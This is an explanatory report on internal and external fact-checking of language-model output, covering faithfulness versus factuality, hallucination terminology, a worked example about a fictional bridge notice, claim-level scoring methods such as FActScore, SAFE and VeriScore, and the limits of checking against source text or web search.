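# Internal and external fact-checking of language-model output: checking generated text against its own source

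## What internal and external fact-checking mean

A large language model is a program that generates text, and people often use one to rework existing text, for example to summarize a news article or put a contract into plain English. The output can read well and still get a number wrong or include a detail that isn't in the original. Fact-checking it means picking out its individual statements and comparing each one with evidence.

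Internal and external fact-checking differ in where the evidence comes from. Internal fact-checking uses only the source text, meaning the text, table, transcript or set of documents that the model received to work on. External fact-checking uses evidence from outside the task, such as an encyclopedia, a database or web pages, which usually has to be found first. In both cases, a program or another model, called the checker, compares the statement with the evidence and gives a verdict. Internal fact-checking is already routine, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on one such checker, calls it "a standard safeguard for AI-written text".

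Changing only the evidence can change the result. When *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) turned off web search so that the checkers had only the source, summaries by people scored below those of all five language models. On one dataset, this reversed the order found with source and web evidence combined.

### Where the words come from

Both terms come from journalism. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes internal fact-checking as checks that publishers of newspapers, magazines and books make before they print, and external fact-checking as the work of dedicated organisations such as PolitiFact, which rates the statements of American politicians. Time magazine provided an early example of internal fact-checking when it set up a research department to verify every word before publication. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*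 (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) gives "in-house" and "ante hoc" as other names for internal fact-checking, and "post-hoc" for external fact-checking.

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes a "magazine model" in which someone who had no part in the reporting checks each claim in a story, line by line, against the journalist's source material. The comparison with language models is good up to a point. The procedure is almost the same if a model replaces the journalist and the source text replaces the notes and transcripts.

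Borel and colleagues add that magazine checkers sometimes interview people again or find new sources. Some outlets want checkers to stay with what the journalist supplied, while others like them to do original reporting. At The New Yorker, checkers try to speak to every person a story mentions. For one article about an Iraqi SWAT team, two of them set out to call 42 people, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017).

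Journalists call fact-checking internal when a publication's own staff do it before publication, and external when outsiders do it afterward. This report classifies checks by the evidence they use. When a magazine's fact-checker phones people to confirm a story, a journalist would call the check internal, but it is external here because the calls bring in evidence that was not in the writer's file. The same is true when a newspaper checks a model's summary with a web search before printing it. If a watchdog group compares a published summary with the original article, the check is external to a journalist but internal here.

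### A bridge, four outputs and three verdicts

Suppose a model receives this notice about an invented bridge:

> The Harbour Bridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its six piers. Repairs will cost £4.2 million and should finish in October.

Here are four outputs it might produce:

- **A.** The Harbour Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in two piers.
- **B.** The Harbour Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in six piers.
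- **C.** The Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1931, closed in March.
- **D.** Repairs to the Harbour Bridge will cost £4.2 million.

Two more relevant facts are not in the notice. The bridge did open in 1931, and the repairs will cost £2.4 million. The notice gives a different figure because whoever typed it swapped the digits.

A fact-check evaluates claims, which are individual checkable statements taken from the output. An atomic claim contains a single piece of information. Output C contains two atomic claims, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that it closed in March. They need separate verdicts because the notice relates to each one differently.

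The verdicts depend on entailment, the relation between two texts when a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. It runs in one direction. Anyone who accepts that the bridge closed on 3 March must accept that it closed in March, but a reader who knows only the month cannot get back to the day. Write *E* for the evidence and *c* for the claim, and there are three possible verdicts:

- *supported*: *E* entails *c*;
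- *contradicted*: *E* conflicts with *c*, so that a reader who accepts *E* must reject *c*;
- *unsupported*: *E* does neither.

*E* is the source text in an internal check and whatever the search finds in an external check, but the definitions stay the same. Guo and colleagues likewise describe claim verification as a form of textual entailment. They prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the systems often do not assess the evidence itself. A verdict therefore depends on both the claim and the evidence. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931" is unsupported by the notice but would be supported by the city's building records.

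The notice supports every claim in A. It contradicts B, because it reports cracks in two of the six piers, not all six. It supports the March closure in C but does not support the opening date. It also supports D.

### Faithfulness and factuality

In D, the model reproduced its source exactly but the figure is wrong, so one word for "correct" is not enough. Faithfulness means that the output agrees with its source text, whether or not the source is true. Factuality means that the output agrees with the world, whether or not the source contains the information. The four outputs differ on these two properties as follows.

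| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | A: cracks in two piers | D: repairs at £4.2 million |
| **The source does not support it** | C: opened in 1931 | B: cracks in six piers |

An internal check sorts claims into the rows of this table. Even a perfect one will pass D and flag C, because the notice contains nothing that could reveal the misprint or confirm the date.

An external check aims at the columns, but it reaches them only through evidence that people have agreed to trust. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that factuality needs an oracle, an authority outside the model that settles what is true, and that such an oracle can be hard to define and at times controversial. The contractor's invoice could serve as the oracle for the repair bill, but it is less clear what could settle the number of people at a protest or the cause of a recession.

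The bottom left cell also includes true claims that contradict the source. For example, an output might put the repairs at £2.4 million, which is true but contradicts the notice. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the input says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. An internal check has to report a contradiction here, but its result doesn't show whether the model has corrected an error or made one.

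### What the literature calls the errors

Researchers usually call a departure from the source a hallucination, and they classify hallucinations using pairs of terms that are easy to confuse with "internal" and "external".

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. The error in output B is intrinsic, because the notice gives six as the total number of piers and the output uses it for the cracks. The 1931 in output C is extrinsic. An internal check looks for both kinds of error, since both depart from the source. "Extrinsic" here describes a type of error and is unrelated to "external", which describes the evidence used in a check.

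Later definitions tie intrinsic errors more closely to contradiction. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines both kinds of error using the set of assertions in the input, I(x), and the set in the output, O(y). The output is intrinsically hallucinated if some assertion in O(y) is logically incompatible with I(x), and extrinsically hallucinated if some assertion in O(y) is not entailed by I(x). The second condition also covers every contradiction, because a text that conflicts with a claim does not entail it. To keep the two categories separate, "extrinsic" has to mean neither entailed nor incompatible, which is the verdict *unsupported*.

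Gumaan also requires that no accessible source can verify an extrinsic addition. The 1931 date would therefore not count as extrinsic, since building records could confirm it. The wider sense, without this requirement, is more useful for a check that sees only the source. Maynez and colleagues also intended the wider sense, since they have a separate term, "factual hallucination", for content that is true but absent from the document. They accepted such content where it improves a summary, but noted that researchers disagreed about this. For Gumaan, whether additions are acceptable depends on the task. Translation and faithful summarisation allow none, but open-ended dialogue may need them.

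Some researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. They treat content as inconsistent with the input even if the input only fails to support it, so an addition like the one in output C can count as intrinsic. Anyone comparing error rates from two papers needs to check each paper's definitions first.

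A second pair of terms depends on the task the model was given. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines a closed-domain hallucination as information that a model makes up when instructed to use only a given context, such as a detail in a summary that was not in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input. Internal fact-checking is a way to find closed-domain hallucinations. If a user asks when the Harbour Bridge opened, an internal check has no source text to compare the answer with.

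### Two other meanings of "internal"

Much writing on language models uses "internal" for things inside the model, such as the information that training has left in its parameters. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, judges this "internal knowledge" unreliable as the sole basis for a fact-check and contrasts it with evidence from a search.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in which a checker receives a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and estimates the probability that it is true. The checker may not search, and it does not see the input from which the claim was generated. This method is meant to measure factuality. It cannot measure faithfulness, because it would give "cracks in two piers" the same score whatever the notice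 contained.

The other meaning is a signal read from the network while it runs, such as the probability the model assigns to each word or the hidden states, which are the numbers each layer computes on the way to an output. These signals might seem to offer a shortcut, because signs of uncertainty about a sentence may mean that the source does not support it.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested the idea with 46 measures of uncertainty, most of them computed from such signals and the rest from the generated text alone. One test used RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the source or lacks support in it. Each measure was scored by the probability that it assigns a flawed output higher uncertainty than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance.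 On RAGTruth, the averages for families of measures were close to 0.5. For one of the three models, Llama-2-13B, the best predictor of flaws was the length of the output, which scored 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure scored 0.69. All three models are small and old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones, but they give little reason to rely on a model's confidence instead of reading the source.

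Some papers use "internal" and "external" in almost the opposite way from this report. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) calls a filter "internal" when it relies on probes inside the model and "external" when it compares claims with documents.

A single check can also mix the two meanings, because the checker is often a language model that has learned facts in training. *RefChecker* (2024) found that checkers may rely on those facts even when given the context. If a checker's training data covered the opening of the Harbour Bridge, it might mark the 1931 date as supported because the date is true, which would be a mistake because the notice doesn't contain it.

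## Why the source text can serve as the evidence

Marking the 1931 date as supported is a mistake only if the notice is the right standard for the output. The notice is the right standard for some tasks, such as summarisation. A person who asks a model to summarise the notice about the Harbour Bridge wants its content in fewer words, so the notice determines which statements may appear in the summary. The notice is also already available, because the model needed it to write the summary. The checker can therefore compare the two texts without searching for evidence.

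This reasoning holds under three conditions. The task has to forbid new information, because otherwise an addition is not an error. The checker needs everything the model was given, or it will flag supported claims as unsupported. And the user has to want to know what the source says, or already accept the source as reliable, because the comparison cannot reveal mistakes in the source.

### Tasks that fix their own content

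*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks that require faithfulness, such as summarising, from tasks that require factuality, such as answering a trivia question from memory. Maynez and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction between open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, and tasks like summarising a document or describing a table.

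A model can be good at answering questions from memory and poor at keeping to a supplied document, or the reverse. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on both tasks in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on keeping to a document, at 69.9% and 69.0%, but scored 30.7% and 76.4% on questions answered from memory. Gemini 3 Pro's much greater knowledge of the world did not make it more faithful to a document, so a test of world knowledge is a poor substitute for comparing the text with its source.

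Having the source also makes it possible to filter out unsupported output. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper, argues on statistical grounds that some models will inevitably make false statements about the world. It finds no such argument for closed-domain hallucinations, because someone can compare each output with its source and discard the ones that fail. It also cites the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, in which GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 29 percentage points at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and by 19 points at avoiding open-domain ones. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the argument assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. Even so, an answer given from memory can't be filtered this way until someone finds evidence to check it against.

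*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much a small model trained to spot hallucinations depends on the source, by removing the source from its input without retraining it. On summaries, the model's F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) fell by 24%. On question answering it fell by only 1%, because the wrong answers in that test were often recognisable from the question alone. Some of the 24% drop may come from giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on, but the gap between the two tasks is large.

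Checking an output against its source can show whether its claims are supported, but not whether it includes what the user needs. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The financial report supports this answer, but the answer is useless. Their benchmark therefore disqualifies such responses in a separate step.

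### The instruction decides whether an addition is an error

Output C gave 1931 as the year the bridge opened. Whether that was an error depends on what the user had asked for. Every example in the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues includes an instruction to use only the supplied document, even where outside knowledge conflicts with it. Under that rule, a model that silently corrected the repair bill to £2.4 million would fail. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate, uses a similar prompt and adds "Do not infer."

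Other prompts encourage the model to add material that is not in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes hallucination as "prompt-dependent", and its own prompts differ in whether they allow such additions. Its prompt for European Union legislation forbids any information, legal interpretation or comparison that is absent from the document. Its prompt for research papers requests a summary for readers with no specialised background, with an analogy where useful and a short definition of any technical term that has to stay.

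Suppose a paper on asthma uses the word "bronchodilator" without defining it. A lay summary that defines it as a drug that opens the airways follows its instructions, even though the paper does not support the definition. A summary of a regulation that added a definition like this would break its instructions. This difference helps explain why human summaries of research papers scored badly when the checkers had only the source.

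*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) shows how common such explanations are. Annotators with biomedical degrees compared 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, sentence by sentence, with the reviews' scientific abstracts. The reviews' authors had written the summaries themselves. Of 2,740 sentences, 1,213 (44%) were explanations added for lay readers, and 796 of those had no matching passage in the abstract. A strict check against the abstract would therefore flag 29% of the sentences, even though You and Guo assume the summaries are accurate throughout.

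That percentage is approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were added explanations (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The full reviews may also contain some of what the abstracts leave out.

Checking goes wrong when the writer and the checker follow different rules. The checker prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as unfaithful if it "introduces information not present in the source" or if the case is doubtful. That rule suits a summary of legislation, but it would flag the added definition of "bronchodilator". The checker's instructions need to specify what the writer was allowed to do. You and Guo's checker first sorts the sentences, then looks for outside evidence only for the added explanations.

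Even the strictest instruction cannot exclude all outside knowledge, because readers need some to understand a text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The paper lists this as a hard case because such knowledge varies from person to person. A workable rule is to allow what a reader needs to understand the source and to exclude new facts about its subject. This rule excludes the 1931 date, because the notice makes sense without it.

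### The checker needs the whole input

If a checker receives only the first sentence of the bridge notice, it will mark output D as unsupported, because the repair cost is in the second sentence. Older checkers often made this kind of mistake because they could read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) reports that these checkers had to cut, on average, more than half of a long document, so a claim taken from the later pages could look invented.

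Bishop and colleagues' remedy was to compare each summary sentence with the three most similar sentences in the source and their neighbours. This covers the whole document, but it reintroduces a search, which can miss relevant passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers with a similar method and found that they became less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the document at once. A claim such as "The court rejected most of the applicant's arguments" is difficult to check because no single passage is enough to establish it.

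One of the six checkers could read 32,000 tokens at a time, and newer models can read far more. Some sources are still very long, such as the Chinese web novels in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which can exceed 100,000 characters.

A checker can also lack parts of the input for reasons other than length. In the same paper, models summarised conference talks from both the video and the transcript, but the checkers had only the transcript. If a slide showed a result that the speaker never read out, the checkers could mark a summary that reported it faithfully as *unsupported*.

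The user's message is part of the input too. If it mentions that the number 12 bus crosses the Harbour Bridge, the summary may repeat this, and a checker that has only the notice will flag the claim as unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this by counting a claim as grounded if either the user's message or the document supports it.

A checker can also make mistakes if it is given text that the model never received. Suppose the council later issues a corrected notice with the £2.4 million figure, and the checker is given that version. It will mark output D as contradicting the source, although the model copied the figure correctly from the notice it received.

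### Reporting a source or relying on it

A press officer and an accountant at the council might both request a summary of the notice and receive output D. It gives the right answer to the press officer, who wants to know what residents have been told. But the accountant wants to know what the repairs will cost, and the resulting budget is wrong by £1.8 million.

Rashkin and colleagues propose that a claim *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". D passes this test because the notice puts the cost of the repairs at £4.2 million. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is true, and treat the quality of the source as a separate question. The press officer can keep the words "according to the notice", but the accountant drops them and so depends on the notice being right.

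Professional fact-checkers do not trust a source in that way. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, quote the rule that fact-checkers should "never parrot or trust sources", and note that fact-checkers consider where their evidence came from and explain this to readers. An internal check skips that work. This is reasonable if someone has already done it, as when a hospital summarises its own laboratory reports, or if the document is itself the authority. A signed contract, for example, establishes the terms of an agreement, so there is little else to check a summary of those terms against.

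Neither is the case for a forwarded message about a miracle cure. A completely faithful summary of the message would pass the check on every claim, and a reader who saw only the result might take it as a sign that the cure works.

### How much truth a "supported" verdict carries

If the source is true, any claim it entails is true and any claim it contradicts is false. A claim that the source neither entails nor contradicts could be true or false.

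Maynez and colleagues give a real example of an unsupported claim that is true. A BBC article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, but the journalist's summary correctly gives it as 2016.

For a supported claim, it is possible to put a lower limit on the probability that it is true:

P(claim true) ≥ P(source true and claim entailed)

Whenever both conditions on the right hold, the claim is true. The sign is "≥" because the claim might also be true when they don't both hold, as with a lucky guess. "Source true" needs to cover only the part of the source that the claim depends on.

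Suppose that 98% of the relevant statements in a source are true, and that 95% of the claims the checker passes follow from the source. If the two kinds of error are independent, the limit is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, the share of passed claims that both follow from the source and rest on true statements.

The two events may not be independent. A hastily written report, for example, is more likely both to contain errors and to confuse the checker. But however the events are related, the probability on the right is at least 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93, so assuming independence makes almost no difference here. The assumption matters more when the figures are lower. If each were 0.7, the limit would be 0.49 under independence and 0.40 in the worst case.

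These figures are for a single claim. If a summary contains ten such claims and their errors are independent, the limit for all ten being true is 0.931¹⁰, or about 0.49. A perfect checker would raise the limit for one claim to 0.98, and raising it further would require a better source.

The formula also shows why researchers prefer "supported" to "true", since "true" would assume that the source is accurate. Guo and colleagues point out that most automated fact-checking assumes a trusted source and defines truth as agreement with it. They warn that it would be dangerous for such systems to make stronger claims about the world. The same caution applies to external checks, since an encyclopedia can also contain errors.

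### Why public claims are different

Researchers have criticised fact-checking systems for assuming that the necessary evidence is available. The criticism is fair for claims that circulate in public. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the false claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers took up the claim, no document stated that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one.

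Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 misleading claims. In only 20 cases did the fact-checkers find evidence that directly ruled out the claim. In 49, they relied on knowing where the claim came from, and showed that its basis did not support it or was not credible. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation does not deny spying, so it cannot refute the claim by itself. But a reader who knows that the claim is based on that legislation can use the text to show that the claim does not follow from it.

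Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a "source guarantee". It is hard to establish automatically for public claims, because the origin of a claim is often not clear from its text. A summary has this guarantee because the document it should rest on is known. Any claim in the summary that does not follow from that document is a fault, even if nobody has proved the claim false. When a web search finds no evidence for a claim, by contrast, the claim may be false or the search may have been poor.

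Unlike in the tax example, a language model may have learned the 1931 date in training, so the claim may not have come from the notice. The notice can still serve as the evidence because the instruction makes it the only permitted basis for claims. If the instruction allows background knowledge, the guarantee no longer covers what the model adds, and those additions need outside evidence like any public claim.

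### Private, new and fictional sources

For some documents, such as the minutes of a closed meeting or a patient's notes from this morning, there is nothing outside the source to check the generated text against. A web search might even do harm by turning up a different company or patient with the same name.

New work can't be checked against outside sources for a while. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* was still unreleased when its authors had five models each write an abstract from the manuscript. Gemini's abstract listed "FactCheck" among the study's methods, but the method was called FaStFact. The place to find the correct name was the manuscript.

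Checking a summary of fiction against outside evidence can give the wrong result. If a story is set in a city on Venus, a summary that mentions the city is faithful, although outside evidence would contradict it. The prompt for the Chinese novels forbids events, characters, places and causes that are not in the book, and Mujahid and colleagues included science fiction stories among their test documents. The limit on the probability of truth doesn't help here, because the source itself is not true. Checking against the source is still useful, since the reader only wants to know what happens in the story.

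## How checking against outside evidence works

A person who asks a model for a biography of an actor usually supplies no source text, so a checker has to look elsewhere for evidence. A checker also needs outside evidence for background information that a summary adds with the user's permission. An external check typically has six stages: it splits the output into claims, makes each claim understandable on its own, chooses which claims to check, retrieves evidence, judges each claim and combines the verdicts.

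*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks model-written biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) uses Google Search instead. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google but checks only claims that outside evidence could plausibly settle. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the checker.

### Preparing the claims

A single verdict often doesn't fit a whole sentence. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, as output C did with the bridge's closure and opening date. All three systems therefore use a language model to break the text into shorter claims.

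Splitting text into claims can go too far. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one passage about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum. The first was "Longwood House is a place". Each claim counts separately, so a trivial truth can raise the score as much as an important one. Other sentences are hard to split without losing meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate victory that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one led to the other. An internal check also has to split the output and can make the same mistakes.

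Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is a poor search query because it doesn't name the film. FActScore leaves such references unchanged but adds the name of the biography's subject to its search. SAFE uses a model to rewrite every claim so that it stands alone. VeriScore avoids this extra step by showing the model up to three sentences before and one after the sentence it is splitting. An internal check needs less of this work because the source can show what a claim refers to. "It closed in March" is clear enough when checked against a notice about one bridge, but not against a report on twenty bridges.

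Some statements can't be verified against outside evidence. One text in Song and colleagues' study, for example, compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. VeriScore leaves out such comparisons, along with opinions, advice and fiction. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from short stories. SAFE instead uses a model to filter claims by their relevance to the user's question, but Song and colleagues found that this filter also removed claims worth checking.

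An internal check can keep nearly every claim for checking. If a summary of the bridge notice said that the council regretted the disruption, a web search could hardly settle whether the council felt regret, but a checker could read the notice to see whether it expresses any.

### Retrieving the evidence

FActScore searches a saved copy of Wikipedia and gives the checker the five passages that best match the claim (Lage and Ostermann, *OpenFActScore*, 2025). SAFE has a model write a search query, runs it on Google, and does this five times for each claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and takes up to ten results. It does not open the pages, so the checker gets only each page's title, link and snippet (the short extract Google displays).

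The number of searches grows with the number of claims in a response. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, report that an average response of 14 sentences contains 23 verifiable claims. VeriScore would run 23 searches to check them, and SAFE would run 115.

Newer systems adjust their searches as they go. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the checker either gives a verdict or searches again at each step. Compared with systems that search a fixed number of times, this cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 and the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6, with slightly better results. The saving comes partly from claims that the checker judges without searching. Those verdicts rely on the model's memory, so the user has no page to look at. *SAGE* (Badshah and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that summarises its findings and uses the summary to improve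 its next query.

An internal check uses retrieval only when the source is too long for the checker to read at once. Some researchers also run these scorers with the source text instead of Wikipedia or Google.

### Judging the claims and scoring the output

In FActScore, the checker receives the retrieved passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?" Song and colleagues began with three verdicts for VeriScore. Their human annotators compared 320 claims with search results and judged 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the undecided claims into a single "unsupported" category.

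Merging contradicted and unsupported claims loses little information in a web search, but it would lose more in an internal check. Output B contradicts the notice on the number of cracked piers, so an editor can correct the number from the notice. Output C adds an opening date that isn't in the notice, so the editor has to delete it or look it up elsewhere.

The last stage turns the verdicts into a score. If an output contains *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its FActScore is

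S / N

A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers. A model can therefore do well by declining difficult questions or writing very little. VeriScore uses a measure taken from SAFE that also rewards the number of supported claims:

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on *R*. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that kind of prompt. The score is zero if *S* is zero.

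Suppose *K* is 24. A response with 16 claims, 12 of them supported, has *P* = 0.75 and *R* = 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.6. A response with only three claims, all supported, has a FActScore of 1 but an F1@K of about 0.22. A longer response can raise *R* but lower *P*. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of supported claims in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

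An internal check can use *S* / *N*, but *K* makes little sense for a summary, because a user who asks for one sentence does not want 24 claims, even if other models would have written that many. For a single summary, a list of the unsupported claims is more useful than a score.

### Agreement with people, and cost

Checking a biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4. They reported that their automatic scores came within 2 percentage points of the scores based on human verdicts, but they had to pick the best version of the checker for each model. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for the search-based PerplexityAI. Even when the average score is accurate, many individual verdicts can be wrong, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out.

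Zhao and colleagues compared verdicts claim by claim. Three annotators with free access to the web judged 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The comparison included their own checker, BAFE, which searches Wikipedia first and then Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
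|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's 70% conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. Min and colleagues' annotators had to judge claims by Wikipedia, while Zhao and colleagues' annotators could use any page. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, "not supported" was therefore the correct label in Min and colleagues' study but a checker's mistake in Zhao and colleagues' study.

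Scores depend on the checker as well as the evidence. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt FActScore with open models and scored ten language models. The models ranked in the same order as with the original ChatGPT-based checker, but GPT-4's score dropped from 73 to 50. Scores like these can rank models, but they are much less useful for estimating how many errors a particular text contains.

Song and colleagues first tested whether people could do VeriScore's task consistently, and three annotators agreed fully on 82% of 50 claims. A small open model trained to replace the commercial checker reached an F1 of 0.84 against human verdicts. The version built on commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 responses, or about $2.60 each. The figures in the table above come from different texts and models, so this doesn't show that VeriScore is more expensive than SAFE.

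VeriScore also takes about 100 seconds and 60 model or search calls per response. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which made the process 6.6 times faster. The model's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, so the two don't always agree.

### Where outside evidence falls short

An external check can fail when the evidence exists but the search doesn't bring it together. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search snippet mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. An expert might be able to settle it from several books. Song and colleagues conclude that with such claims, it is hard to tell an invention from a fact that the search couldn't establish.

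The collection may be incomplete. A model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore rejected this true claim because it checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, and the information was on the film's page.

The benefit of a wider search varies from test to test. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and found little change. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. These correlations compare totals, so the verdicts on individual claims could still differ.

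Running more searches does not reliably improve fact-checking. BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE did, although it ran at most one Google search per claim. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and suggested that the extra text could distract the checker.

Pages can also be wrong. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicted itself on how many awards the producer of *Kick* had won for the film. A table correctly listed one award, while the article's text mentioned several and cited a news story that did not support this. A checker's verdict would depend on which passage it retrieved. FActScore assumes that its knowledge source contains no such conflicts.

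Other pages were once correct but are now out of date. A travel guide from last year might describe the Harbour Bridge as open to traffic, and a checker that found it could mark the March closure as contradicted. FActScore's saved copy of Wikipedia has the same weakness because it contains nothing about events after it was saved.

### When there is no coverage

New events are the hardest to check because there may be no page about them. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models write 92 news stories from prompts with deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. One prompt asked for a report of a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. Newspapers don't report that an eruption didn't happen, so a search is unlikely to find a direct denial, as with the claim about sharks and the COVID-19 vaccine.

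The researchers extracted the checkable claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first without a search and then with up to five Google results for each claim. Without a search, it gave no assessment for 45% of the claims and a wrong one for 4.7%. With a search, it gave no assessment for 16% and a wrong one for 13%. The share of claims that received a correct verdict with sound reasoning rose from 49% to 69%.

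That improvement came entirely from the false claims. With search, the checker correctly rejected 70% of false claims, up from 38%, but correctly accepted only 67% of true ones, down from 87%. The overall figure rose because 76% of the claims in the test were false. In an ordinary news report, where most claims are true, the same checker could do more harm than good.

The search returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right about 64. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list of results prompted it to guess "false". That guess is usually right when most claims in the collection are false, but no evidence supports it. A checker that finds nothing should return *unsupported* and tell the user that the search was empty.

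Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 involved irrelevant results, 27 faulty reasoning and 10 no results at all. GPT-4o is now an old model, and better ones may make fewer reasoning errors, but they can't retrieve a report that nobody has written. Claims from local news are especially difficult to check. Without search, GPT-4o failed to reach a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of them, compared with 39% of claims from national and international news.

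### Changing only the evidence

In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared several kinds of evidence on the same task. They used 819 news summaries from a benchmark whose makers had altered names and other details to create errors. Two correction systems, CoVe and RARR, wrote questions about each summary, answered them and used the answers to revise it. The answers came from the memory of GPT-4o-mini, from one of three search engines or from the original article.

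Checking against the article gave the best results. A language model rated the overall quality of RARR's revisions at 75 out of 100 with the article, 69 with the best search results and 65 from memory. CoVe's scores were 70, 56 and 50 respectively. With DuckDuckGo, the weakest of the three search engines, both systems did worse than from memory alone. The ratings used a human-written summary of the same article as the reference, which favours the article but is a reasonable standard for a summary.

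Search can lead a correction away from the source article. In one example, a summary reported that the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up, had been arrested on fraud charges. CoVe's revision, based on Bing, added that the company had shut down and that its chairman had stepped down. It also contradicted itself by reporting the arrest and then saying there was no news of it. The two additions may be true, but a strict summary should not include them if they are not in the article.

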